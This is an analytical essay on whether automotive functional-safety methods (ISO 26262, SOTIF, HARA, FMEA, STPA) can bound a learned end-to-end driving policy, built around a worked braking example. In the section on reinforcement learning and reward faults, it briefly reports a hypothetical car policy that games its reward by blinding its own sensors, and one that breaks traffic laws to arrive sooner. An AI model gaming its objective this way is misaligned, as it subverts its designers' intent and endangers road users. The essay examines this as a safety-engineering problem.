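# Can automotive functional safety methods bound the behaviour of a learned driving policy?

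## What do automotive safety methods ask for, and what would a bound be?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. For road vehicles, the reference standard is ISO 26262, which is voluntary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and reissued it in December 2018. The standard's aim is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. Engineers who follow it list what could go wrong, grade each danger, write stricter requirements for dangers with higher grades, and document an argument that the result is safe enough.

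Those steps suit a component whose behaviour an engineer has written down in advance. A learned driving policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that maps observations such as camera images to driving actions, and nobody writes that mapping by hand. We need to know what the established methods require, and define what would count as a limit, before we can say whether they can limit what such a policy does in conditions unlike its training data.

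### From item to safety case

ISO 26262 is the automotive adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard modelled on an industrial plant and its control system. In a plant, engineers can often add a separate protection system to dangerous equipment. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), the guide to the series, notes that this separation is not always possible in cars, because a vehicle's safety depends on how its control systems themselves behave.

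Work begins with an *item*, a system or group of systems that implements a function at the level of the whole vehicle. Engineers then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They work out how the item could malfunction, then combine each resulting hazard with a situation the vehicle might be in to form a *hazardous event*. They grade each event as either one of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from ASIL A (least stringent) to ASIL D, or "QM" (quality management), which means the maker's ordinary quality processes are enough. Every event with an ASIL needs at least one *safety goal*, a top-level requirement to prevent or mitigate the event.

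A functional safety concept then states what functionality will achieve the goal, a technical safety concept states how the system will implement it, and further requirements cover individual pieces of hardware and software. In the guide's airbag example, one hazard is unintended deployment, so the goal is that the airbag deploys only in a crash that requires it. The functional concept can specify a redundant check on whether the vehicle is in a collision. The technical concept can specify two independent accelerometers with different orientations and two independent firing circuits, so that the airbag fires only if both circuits close.

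Engineers draw this sequence as a V. Down the left side, they refine goals into requirements, architecture and code; up the right side, they test each level against its counterpart on the left. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that each requirement inherits the ASIL of the safety goal above it, which determines how rigorously developers must work. The software part of the edition they examined listed 75 techniques, with a strength of recommendation for each ASIL. For example, it made no recommendation for or against independent parallel redundancy at ASIL A and B, recommended it at C and strongly recommended it at D. Designers may also use ASIL decomposition, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines as assigning redundant requirements to sufficiently independent elements so that each can have a lower ASIL. The V depends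 on engineers being able to specify a component's behaviour at one level and check the next level against it.

An ASIL mostly governs how carefully people develop a system or component. It comes with numerical targets only for random hardware failures. "ASIL D software" is therefore software whose developers used the most demanding methods on the list, with no specified failure rate per hour. IEC 61508 states its own integrity levels in probabilistic terms, which ISO gives as the main reason for using a different name.

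The final step is the *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. For the airbag, the top claim might be that it will not fire without a crash. The argument would be that two independent sensors must agree first. The evidence would include test reports, the results of deliberately injecting faults, and an analysis of anything that could disable both sensors at once. A reviewer can then challenge a specific part of the argument, for example by asking whether the sensors share a power supply. ISO 26262 requires a safety case but gives developers little practical guidance on how to build or judge the argument.

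### How three ratings make a grade

Analysts grade a hazardous event on three scales. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020), a study for the US Federal Transit Administration, reproduces the scales and the full matrix.

*Severity* is the estimated harm, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) through S2 (severe injuries that the victim will probably survive) to S3 (fatal injuries, or injuries where survival is uncertain). *Exposure* is the estimated probability that the vehicle is in the situation, from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). *Controllability* is the estimated ability of the people involved to avert the harm, from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible). Becker and colleagues suggest that C2 could mean that 90–99% of trained drivers avert the hazard, and C3 that fewer than 90% of average drivers do. Each scale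 also has a class 0, such as "no injuries" for severity, which lies outside the matrix.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
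| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Each grade in the table follows from the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Only the top class on all three scales produces a D, and each step down on any scale lowers the grade by one.

Rarity can offset severity, so an uncontrollable, fatal event in a very improbable situation (S3, E1, C3) is rated only ASIL A. The grade therefore depends heavily on how the analyst describes the situation. "Pedestrian in the lane" is common, but adding "carrying a ladder at dusk" makes it rare, and an analyst can lower almost any grade by defining situations narrowly enough. Becker and colleagues warn about this and report that situations must stay broad enough to avoid lowering the ASIL inappropriately.

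The ratings also rest on judgement. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests large language models on real industrial HARAs, notes that the core ratings still depend on experts. Car makers rarely publish their analyses, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) sets out a complete one for a driverless truck that shields roadworks on German motorways. Experts supplied all the severity and controllability ratings, and the team had data for only a few aspects of exposure. Industry guidance narrows the spread somewhat. *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), from the engineering society SAE International, offers a method and example results for collision hazards in motion control systems. But the range that Becker and colleagues took from an earlier version for "insufficient braking"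 in light vehicles still ran from QM to D.

### A worked example: the car that does not brake

The example here is a driverless car for city streets, in which a single neural network turns camera images into steering and braking commands. The car has no separate planner and no person ready to take over. SAE classifies this as Level 4 automation, which means the system drives without human supervision but only inside its *operational design domain* (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. In this example, the ODD is urban streets in dry daylight at up to 50 km/h.

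The item is the driving function. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) finds malfunctions by applying four guide phrases to each function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. For braking, the corresponding malfunctions are that the car does not brake, brakes for no reason, brakes too weakly, or brakes intermittently. If the car loses braking when a pedestrian or a stopped vehicle is ahead, the hazardous event is "fails to brake for an obstacle in its lane".

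Severity is S3, since a pedestrian may well die when a car hits them at 50 km/h. Exposure is E4, since something blocks the lane on almost every urban trip.

Controllability is harder to rate, because the scale was developed with a driver in mind. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, quote the definition as the ability to avoid harm through the timely reactions of the driver. They conclude that it cannot apply directly at Level 4 or at Level 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. Becker and colleagues quote a wider wording, "the persons involved", which includes people near the vehicle. On that reading controllability can still be rated, because the pedestrian might jump clear, but few people could count on doing so at 50 km/h. Stolte and colleagues likewise rate controllability very low for Level 4 and 5 vehicles with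 passengers, so C3 is the natural choice.

S3, E4 and C3 give ASIL D. The safety goal can read: *the car shall brake in time to avoid hitting an obstacle in its lane.*

Obstacle detection has no fixed grade, and the D in the worked example applies to this car on these streets. If an attentive driver can usually step in, C3 becomes C2 and the grade falls to C. Becker and colleagues graded loss of braking in a bus's automatic emergency braking at C. Across their study they credited trained operators with improving controllability, but they add that this credit may not hold at Levels 4 and 5. Speed also affects the grade. Stolte's truck drives along the hard shoulder at no more than 12 km/h, and its goal of detecting and stopping for obstacles was graded QM because people nearby can generally get out of its way. Pandey and colleagues studied driverless vans in a delivery depot and graded on-board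 obstacle detection QM below 10 mph with pedestrians kept out, and ASIL B at 10–25 mph with pedestrians free to walk anywhere.

Shinde and colleagues propose to the standards bodies that "transferability" take the driver's place. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over from its main driving function to a fallback that brings it to a safe state in time. Its classes run from T0, a seamless transfer, to T3, no defined or achievable fallback. The proposal does not change ISO 26262 itself. The example car has one network and no fallback, so it would be in T3.

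"In time" also has a technical meaning, set by the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the shortest span between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second and needs about 12 metres to stop when braking hard at 8 m/s². If a pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead when the network fails, something else must start braking within roughly 1.3 seconds. This arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Pandey and colleagues allow a van three seconds without communication before it must stop, reasoning that it travels 10 metres in that time at 15 mph, but it actually travels about 20 metres.

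A car that brakes constantly would always meet the goal, but it would risk being hit from behind. Excessive braking is also a hazard, rated ASIL B to C in the SAE guidance that Becker and colleagues cite. A limit on how often the policy fails to brake is therefore of little use without a limit on how often it brakes unnecessarily.

### Faults, and failures without a fault

The car could miss its obstacle for quite different reasons.

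A *random hardware fault* is a physical failure that is unpredictable but occurs at a rate engineers can estimate. For example, a memory cell might flip and corrupt one of the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A *systematic fault* is a mistake in design, code, data or process, such as a software update that swaps the red and blue channels of every camera image. It recurs in every car whenever the same conditions recur. A *functional insufficiency* is a limitation of specification or performance that causes harm although nothing has malfunctioned. For example, the network might fail to brake for an overturned lorry because the lorry's roof resembles nothing that it learned to brake for. The overturned lorry is the *triggering condition*.

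ISO 26262 addresses random hardware faults and systematic faults. ISO 21448, or SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), addresses functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) addresses output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements such as trained models.

The division follows from the scope of ISO 26262. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which contains the HARA, excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. An ASIL therefore gives no assurance about nominal performance, and neither does a QM rating, which means that the HARA assigned no ASIL. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a SOTIF hazard can arise even from a component rated QM.

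The distinction between faults and insufficiencies is less clear for learned components. Salay and colleagues count defects in a training set as faults, which places them within ISO 26262. If developers never collected pictures of overturned lorries, an engineer could classify the omission as a systematic fault in the data or as an insufficiency of the resulting network. The risk is the same either way, but the classification determines which standard's procedures apply.

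### How a policy learns, and where its data stop

Developers train driving policies in two main ways, and often combine them.

In *imitation learning*, the data are recordings of human driving, each pairing an observation with the action the driver took. A loss function measures how much the network's action differs from the driver's, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Salay and colleagues describe an early example in which a network learned to produce steering commands directly from raw sensor data, with no separate stages for lane detection or path planning. Such a policy is *end-to-end*, like the one in the worked example.

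In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores the results, for example with points for progress and penalties for collisions. Training adjusts the policy's weights to raise the expected total score. The policy learns whatever scores well, which may differ from what the designer wanted. Salay and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that avoids the penalty for driving too close to others by exploiting weaknesses in its own sensors, so that they don't detect how close it is.

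Both methods optimise an average over the situations that training happened to contain. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, and overturned lorries appear in one frame in a million. Maximum loss on every one of those frames adds only one millionth to the network's average loss, so correcting the errors would barely improve the training objective. An excellent average score is therefore almost no evidence that the network handles overturned lorries correctly. If the data contain no such frames, the average doesn't measure performance on them at all. Salay and colleagues point out more generally that a training set is necessarily incomplete, that reinforcement learning typically explores only some of the possible behaviours, and that safety-critical cases are often rare.

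The *training distribution* is the pattern of situations from which the training data came. An input is *out of distribution* if that pattern would almost never produce it. The network will still return an action for such an input, because it computes an output for any image of the right size. The action may be correct, since networks generalise, and a network that has learned to stop for upright lorries might also stop for a lorry on its side. Networks also make some errors on familiar inputs. But the developers' test scores came from other kinds of situation, so they don't provide evidence of how well the network handles out-of-distribution inputs.

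Cars encounter such inputs through *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. The difference can come from a change in the surroundings, such as a new type of scooter or a new city, or from the policy's own driving. Human drivers mostly keep to the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few views from beside the kerb. If a policy trained to imitate them drifts a little to the right, the camera image becomes slightly unfamiliar, the next steering command may be slightly worse, and the drift can grow.

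Keeping a car within its ODD does not ensure that it meets only conditions represented in its training data. An ODD is a list of conditions that a person can read and check against a given street. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives a typical slice of one: urban, daytime, dry, at a signalised intersection, at 10 to 15 metres a second. That description doesn't mention what might be lying in the road. The training distribution is a statistical pattern in millions of images, and no one has it written out as a list.

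The overturned lorry on a dry street at noon is thus inside the example car's ODD but may be far outside its training distribution. Conversely, if the developers trained the network on footage from a snowy city, snow is in the training distribution but outside the ODD. A rain sensor, a map or a clock can often show that the car is leaving its ODD, but no comparable instrument measures how far a situation is from the training data.

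### What "bound" can mean

The claim that a method bounds a policy's behaviour can mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

A *worst-case bound* guarantees that the policy acts acceptably on every input in a stated set *X*, so its strength depends on what *X* contains. For example, *X* could be every image that can be made from 10,000 recorded pictures of blocked lanes by brightening or darkening each pixel by up to 2%. A proof that the network brakes on all of *X* would cover even the most unlikely of these images, but not an image of an overturned lorry, unless every pixel in that image was within 2% of the matching pixel in one of the recorded pictures.

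A *statistical bound* allows for failures but limits their rate, at a stated confidence and for a stated distribution of situations. Salako and Muhammad consider a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor within one operational slice, four of them wrong. A conventional calculation then puts the true error rate below about 1.8 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent draws from a stable pattern of use, which Salako and Muhammad acknowledge is at best approximately true of successive moments in one drive. If the pattern of use changes, even only in speed, the calculation no longer supports the bound.

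An *enforced bound* is a limit that another component places on what the policy's commands can do, so it requires nothing of the policy itself. The roadworks truck has one. At first, the goal of staying on the hard shoulder put high ASILs on perception, control logic and actuators. Stolte and colleagues then added a separate goal that caps the steering angle. With the cap, a malfunctioning truck would enter the motorway lane more slowly, giving other drivers longer to react. The ASIL D rating moved to the cap, and the goal of staying on the shoulder dropped to ASIL B. Salako and Muhammad describe a more elaborate arrangement called doer/checker/fallback. A machine-learning channel proposes an action and a *runtime monitor* checks it. A selector then either passes the action on or switches to a fallback that brings the car to a low-risk state.

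For the example car, a cap on steering or speed would hold whatever the camera showed, as long as the cap itself worked. The braking goal is harder to enforce, because a component that overrides the network to brake for an obstacle must first detect the obstacle.

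## Can hazard analysis foresee how a learned policy will fail?

Analysts can list the ways a car can hurt people without knowing what is inside its controller. A car acts on the world mainly by steering, accelerating and braking, so they can apply a few guide phrases to each and get a short list of dangerous behaviours, as the worked example did for braking. Finding out what would make a particular controller behave that way is much harder. If the controller is conventional software, an engineer can read the code and notice, for example, that it discards radar echoes from stationary objects. But nobody can inspect the layers, connections and millions of weights of a neural network to find the scenes in which the car will not brake. Hazard analysis can therefore identify how a car driven by a learned policy might behave dangerously, but mostly can't identify what in the policy would cause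 it.

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers hazardous behaviour and the resulting harm in Clause 6, whatever the cause, and covers causes in Clause 7. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) show how much of the Clause 6 analysis can be done without examining the controller's internals. They modelled a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h), plans to brake gently at 1 m/s², and can brake at 8 m/s² if necessary. They interrupted the braking, let the car speed up again during the gaps, and calculated the worst crash that could result.

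| Total time without braking | Worst impact speed | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No impact | None |
| 1.97–2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29–2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76–3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The severities are for belted people in the front seats of the moving car, and a pedestrian would be hurt far more badly. The calculation would be the same whether a neural network, a hand-written planner or a person was driving. The calculation also turns a vague hazard into a usable requirement. Missing the stopped vehicle in one camera frame does no harm, because the car can brake harder afterwards, but missing it for two seconds in total may cause a crash.

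What the calculation can't supply is how often a given network will miss a stopped vehicle for two seconds. Czarnecki and Kuwajima split the probability of the hazardous event in two:

P(no braking and lane blocked) = P(no braking | lane blocked) × P(lane blocked)

Traffic records can give a fair estimate of how often something blocks the lane. The probability that the policy then fails depends on its neural network and on what is blocking the lane. It could be tiny for vans and close to 1 for overturned lorries.

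### Failure modes when there are no parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's parts or functions, ask how each could fail, and trace how that failure would affect the whole system. For example, if an airbag's accelerometer sticks at zero, the airbag never fires. The US military developed the method in 1949 and Ford adapted it for cars, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018).

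In 2017, Salay and colleagues examined how this analysis applies when one of the parts is a neural network. They found faults in the network's topology, learning algorithm, training set or reward function that have no counterpart in ordinary software. Some other faults sound new but are conventional. A neuron that randomly changes its connections, for instance, is a fault in the software that runs the network. Any of these faults can affect the finished network only by raising its error rate, so there is one failure mode, an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures also take that form, and Salay and colleagues concluded that ISO 26262's existing guidance on failure analysis still applied.

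The conclusion is correct but too general to be very reassuring. In the FMEA entry for the example car, the part is the network, the failure mode is a wrong output, and the effect is that the car fails to brake, brakes for nothing or swerves. The same entry applies to every driving network, so an analyst couldn't use it to tell a network that stops for overturned lorries from one that doesn't.

Engineers cannot get finer FMEA entries by dividing the network into smaller parts either. Salay and colleagues point out that any internal structure an analyst finds in an end-to-end network is a by-product of training, and that retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. An FMEA of those parts might be out of date after the next software update. The effects of a failure are also hard to analyse. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events* notes that analysts of a driverless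 vehicle struggle to find a complete, or even representative, set of scenes in which to examine them. The vehicle in that paper was a truck that drives slowly along a motorway's hard shoulder, and a city street has many more scenes.

Reward faults show the same gap between behaviour and cause. Salay and colleagues attribute their hypothetical car that games its own sensors to a fault in the reward function, which puts it within the reach of ISO 26262. They treat a car that breaks traffic laws to arrive sooner in the same way. A competent HARA would already list "follows too closely" and "runs a red light", but it would omit the sensor trick because that emerged during training and no engineer designed it, though it would be easy to add once someone had seen it happen.

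They also describe a hazard that can arise without a malfunction, when a driver thinks the automation is smarter than it is and stops watching the road. ISO 26262 defines hazards as the result of malfunctions, so they recommended a broader definition. SOTIF has since come to cover many hazards of this kind.

### The four areas, and the one nobody can inspect

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) is separate from the ISO 26262 series because, according to its introduction, that series assumes the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make a system deviate from it. The intended function can itself be dangerous when a system has to perceive its surroundings. The introduction lists poor perception, lack of robustness to varied inputs and unexpected decisions as typical causes that are particularly relevant to machine learning.

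The standard sorts every scenario by whether it leads to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about it. For the example car, the four resulting areas might contain the following.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a van stopped at noon; the car brakes in every test | Area 2: a van stopped in front of a low sun; the car brakes late in tests |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a cargo tricycle that nobody tested; the car would brake | Area 3: an overturned lorry that nobody tested; the car would not brake |

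In SOTIF work, developers move scenarios out of Area 3 by discovering them, and then out of Area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use. For the example car, they might add footage of low sun to the training data, or forbid driving towards a low sun.

*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes one way to discover triggering conditions. The project behind the tool suite compiled a long list of candidates from standards and the state of the art, and expressed them as adjustable parameters of simulated scenarios. A tester runs the driving function with and without a candidate. If performance drops with the candidate present, it is a real triggering condition, and the tester does further runs to find the level at which it starts to affect performance. The project postponed some candidates because they did not fit existing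 standards. According to the paper, the real world contains infinitely many triggering conditions, and nobody can cover them all by hand.

Hazards are harder to find when they depend on a combination of factors. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an obstacle that is hazardous only when other obstacles stand in particular places. A scene described by 20 factors with five settings each has about 95 trillion variants, and that count includes only the factors the analysts identified.

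Hodge and colleagues use language models to identify hazards. One model, running on a laptop, proposes scenarios for an autonomous robot, an independent model critiques them, and a simulator runs the scenarios that pass. The scores then determine whether the next round varies a failure or tries something new. Hodge and colleagues report that this found more edge cases and hazards than baseline generators did. It improves on a team brainstorming at a whiteboard, because a language model has been trained on many descriptions of odd things lying in roads. But a driving network responds to images, so a simulator still has to turn the words "overturned lorry" into a picture, and the network might brake for the simulated lorry but not for a real one.

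To show through such a search that Area 3 is empty, developers would need either a complete list of scenarios, which nobody has, or an argument from the network's design that no unlisted scenario can make it fail. Engineers can sometimes construct such an argument for conventional code, but for a network they would need an understanding of its internals that they lack. Counting the triggering conditions already found doesn't show that Area 3 is empty either, because developers who have found 500 still don't know whether ten or ten million remain.

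The standard therefore sets a weaker goal. Developers have to judge whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small" (quoted in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, 2023). That review notes that the standard does not give the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

How much risk can be removed by finding and fixing hazardous triggering conditions depends on how the risk is spread among them. Suppose a car meets such a condition once every 100,000 km on average. If there are 100 conditions, each turning up once in 10 million km, a fleet that drives 100 million km will meet each about ten times, and its makers can find and fix nearly all of them. Now suppose there are a million conditions, each turning up once in 100 billion km. The fleet will still have about 1,000 encounters, but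 nearly every one will involve a different condition, and fixing all 1,000 would remove only 0.1% of the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this second pattern a heavy tail, and warns that it could make finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios economically infeasible. In that case, even the makers of a car that is safe enough couldn't gather the evidence to show it.

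### STPA: safety as a control problem

A draft of the SOTIF standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), contains an annex on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson of MIT developed this method on the view that accidents come from inadequate control, which need not involve a broken part. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out four stages, which look like this for the example car:

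1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is a death or injury, and the hazard is that the car does not keep enough distance to stop before an obstacle.
2. Model the control structure, meaning who or what commands what, and what information comes back. The network commands the brakes, the brakes slow the car, and the camera reports the changed view.
3. Find the *unsafe control actions*. Analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe: the network does not brake for an obstacle; it brakes when nothing is there; it brakes too late; or it releases the brakes before the car has stopped.
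4. Develop *loss scenarios* that explain why each unsafe action might occur, and derive constraints that would prevent it.

The method's strength is that it can identify hazards in which no component fails. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that the surroundings and the state of the system can make a control action unsafe even when every component in the control loop operates properly. The example car's network might start braking at the right distance for clean asphalt, and the brakes might respond as specified. If loose gravel halves the grip, the stopping distance doubles from 12 metres to 24 and the car hits the pedestrian. An analyst who examined the network and the brakes separately would find nothing wrong with either.

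The first three stages of STPA require no knowledge of the network's internal workings, but stage 4 depends on it. With conventional software, an analyst asks what the control algorithm does and how it represents the world, and might write that "the controller treats the lane as clear because it discards stationary radar echoes". For the example car, the analyst would have to say what about the image causes the network not to brake, and nobody knows how to do that.

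*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study, used STPA to search for triggering conditions. Its analysts began with 103 loss scenarios and kept 55 that could involve a triggering condition. The discarded scenarios mostly concerned faults in control units or communication networks, which belong to ISO 26262. For the control units in the remaining 55, the analysts did not need STPA's usual distinction between a flawed control algorithm and a flawed model of the world, because the possible causes were indistinguishable. They also considered where triggering conditions belong in the control diagram, and found a case for putting them in the box labelled "vehicle in its environment". That placement is sensible, but the box is so broad that it does little to narrow the search.

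### STPA adapted to learned policies

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can read a policy's control logic, so they study the policy through experiments. Their method keeps STPA's definition of losses and hazards, but instead of drawing a control diagram, analysts divide the policy's task into phases and test each one separately. They disturb the sensors, actuators or surroundings in steps, note which unsafe actions appear, and look for statistical links between conditions and failures. They then use the findings to limit where the policy may operate or to change its training, and repeat the cycle.

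They tried it on a simulated quadcopter that had learned, over 20 million training steps, to deliver parcels through a forest. The published results cover one phase, flying around a tree, with 20 runs per condition. The quadcopter succeeded in every run in still air and in a light breeze, 95% of runs in a 4.5 m/s wind, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. It succeeded in 90% of runs with a cluster of three trees and no wind.

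The most useful finding came from the easiest test, with one tree and no wind. The drone had a perfect success rate but flew closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. The success rate alone would not have shown this violation, which was found because the STPA process included writing down a separation constraint.

Senczyszyn and colleagues were less careful in their conclusion than in their method. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles that don't vary in size. But the drone had broken a stated safety constraint even without wind, and one failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. They changed the reward and added wind to the training, but left the results of retraining to future work.

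Senczyszyn and colleagues found a weakness to wind because they tested with wind. They propose tests with fog, sensor noise, delays and blocked views, but give no results for those. The method cannot reveal a weakness to a disturbance that nobody listed, and they say that it may miss rare cases and cannot guarantee that it finds every loss scenario.

In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) instead apply STPA to the process that produces the policy. They treat data collection, training, verification and deployment as stages with their own control actions, any of which can be unsafe. Their case study is a Level 3 motorway function, in which the car drives itself but a driver must take over on request. They list six hazards and 14 representative unsafe control actions, 11 of which occur before the car reaches the road. For example, the team designing the training scenes may leave out the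 glare at tunnel entrances, or the optimisation may favour fast cruising over safe merging.

Analysts trace each unsafe action to possible causes and then derive a requirement. Poor detection of debris on the road, for instance, might come from too few training examples, careless labelling or a network architecture that handles small objects badly. The requirement is a dedicated dataset with its own labelling standard. This is specific enough for a development team to act on immediately, unlike the FMEA entry "wrong output".

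However, Kou and colleagues applied UniSTPA only on paper, without testing a trained model or a car. They say that ordinary STPA would have missed most of the 14 unsafe actions, but they did not run it for comparison. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* counts people and teams among the possible controllers and allows the analysis to begin early in development, so a thorough analyst using ordinary STPA might well have found some of those actions. UniSTPA also covers only modular end-to-end systems, whose perception, navigation and planning parts developers train together but can still tell apart, and the example car's single network has no such parts.

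Motorway engineers already know that tunnel glare, debris and merging traffic are difficult. The analysis can prompt a team to ask which large objects are missing from its data. That question might well have saved the example car from the overturned lorry, but the team has to answer it from its own imagination and experience.

Claims of complete coverage therefore need careful reading. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) combines HARA and STPA with a model of how a hazard turns into a crash. It reports covering 100% of hazards, unsafe control actions and test parameters, against 1% or less for traditional methods. The parameters are the car's speed, the time to collision and the road's friction, in 1,880 simulations of one T-junction. In those simulations, steering around the obstacle avoided 81% of collisions and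 cut the average remaining impact speed from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone to 9.0 km/h. But the framework depends on the stated assumption that the car's perception can determine, in any state, whether a hazard is present. That assumption is false for a network that doesn't recognise an overturned lorry, and full coverage of the three parameters doesn't protect against that failure.

### What an ASIL leaves unmeasured

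None of the three ratings that determine the example car's ASIL D grade concerns the network. Analysts assign the grade before anyone has trained the network, and it would be D whether the network misses one obstacle in ten or one in ten million.

Developers cannot convert "ASIL D" into a failure probability for a learned policy, because the standard's numerical targets cover only the chip that runs the network. A chip can meet its target while the network gives wrong answers. Salay and colleagues add that developers must assume a learned component will fail periodically, and that at high ASILs, more or better training data alone is unlikely to reduce the error rate enough. They therefore wanted the standard to require fault tolerance, such as several pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets.

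SOTIF comes closer to measuring the right thing, because it requires developers to state an *acceptance criterion*, a level of risk they regard as reasonable. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* uses one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. If something blocks the car's lane every two kilometres, the network may miss no more than two in every million blocked lanes. Evidence could show that the network exceeds this limit, although gathering enough of it may be difficult.

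SOTIF also treats rare situations differently. The same paper analyses a hands-off driving feature that wrongly activates on a road beside the motorway it was designed for. The HARA ratings were S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM, so no safety requirement with an ASIL followed. The SOTIF analysis gave the same severity and controllability, but its first screening ignores exposure, so any hazard with both of those ratings above zero goes on to an assessment of the remaining risk. Exposure is considered later, as a probability that somebody has to estimate and defend. This order is better for learned policies because their worst failures may lie in rare situations, where low exposure can reduce the HARA rating to QM.

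### Controllability without a driver

Controllability, the third rating, works least well. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that other road users often have only a limited ability to control a hazardous event. If analysts therefore rate nearly every event C3, the ASIL depends almost entirely on severity and exposure.

Shinde and colleagues proposed their supplement in June 2026. It combines transferability, the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback in time, with *predictability*, how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's actions before they must commit to a response. Transferability evidence must include the driving conditions, the type of fault, the success rate with a confidence interval, and how long the vehicle took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach a safe state. Shinde and colleagues compare the class claimed at the design stage with the class that the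 evidence supports. If a design is claimed to be T0 but achieves only T2, perhaps because parked cars block the hard shoulder, the gap is two classes and the claim is invalid for those conditions.

Predictability has four measures: whether the motion is typical for the context, whether the car's intention is clear, whether its signals match its movements, and whether it jerks or brakes hard for no visible reason. The worst of the four sets the class, from P0 (good) to P3 (bad). The combined controllability class is then

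C = min(3, T + penalty)

where the penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2, and 2 for P3. For the braking goal, with severity S3 and exposure E4, the standard matrix would turn those classes into the following grades:

| | P0 or P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 (seamless fallback) | C0: no ASIL | C1: ASIL B | C2: ASIL C |
| T1 (reliable, degraded fallback) | C1: ASIL B | C2: ASIL C | C3: ASIL D |
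| T2 (partial or uncertain fallback) | C2: ASIL C | C3: ASIL D | C3: ASIL D |
| T3 (no fallback) | C3: ASIL D | C3: ASIL D | C3: ASIL D |

The example car has no fallback, so it stays at ASIL D, which seems right. If it had a fully redundant second system and drove smoothly, its failure to brake would carry no ASIL at all. Nobody would then have to build the second system to any particular standard, although that system is the only reason the grade fell. Shinde and colleagues recognise this danger and, except under narrow conditions, forbid counting a fallback both as a reason for a lower grade and as the measure that satisfies it. They also say that they are not proposing to relax any ASIL. Yet they use the combined class as evidence for the controllability rating in the ASIL table, and note that a low class goes with a lower ASIL. An assessor cannot easily follow both instructions, because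 grades will fall if the new class influences the rating, and the driverless car will still lack a usable controllability rating if it doesn't.

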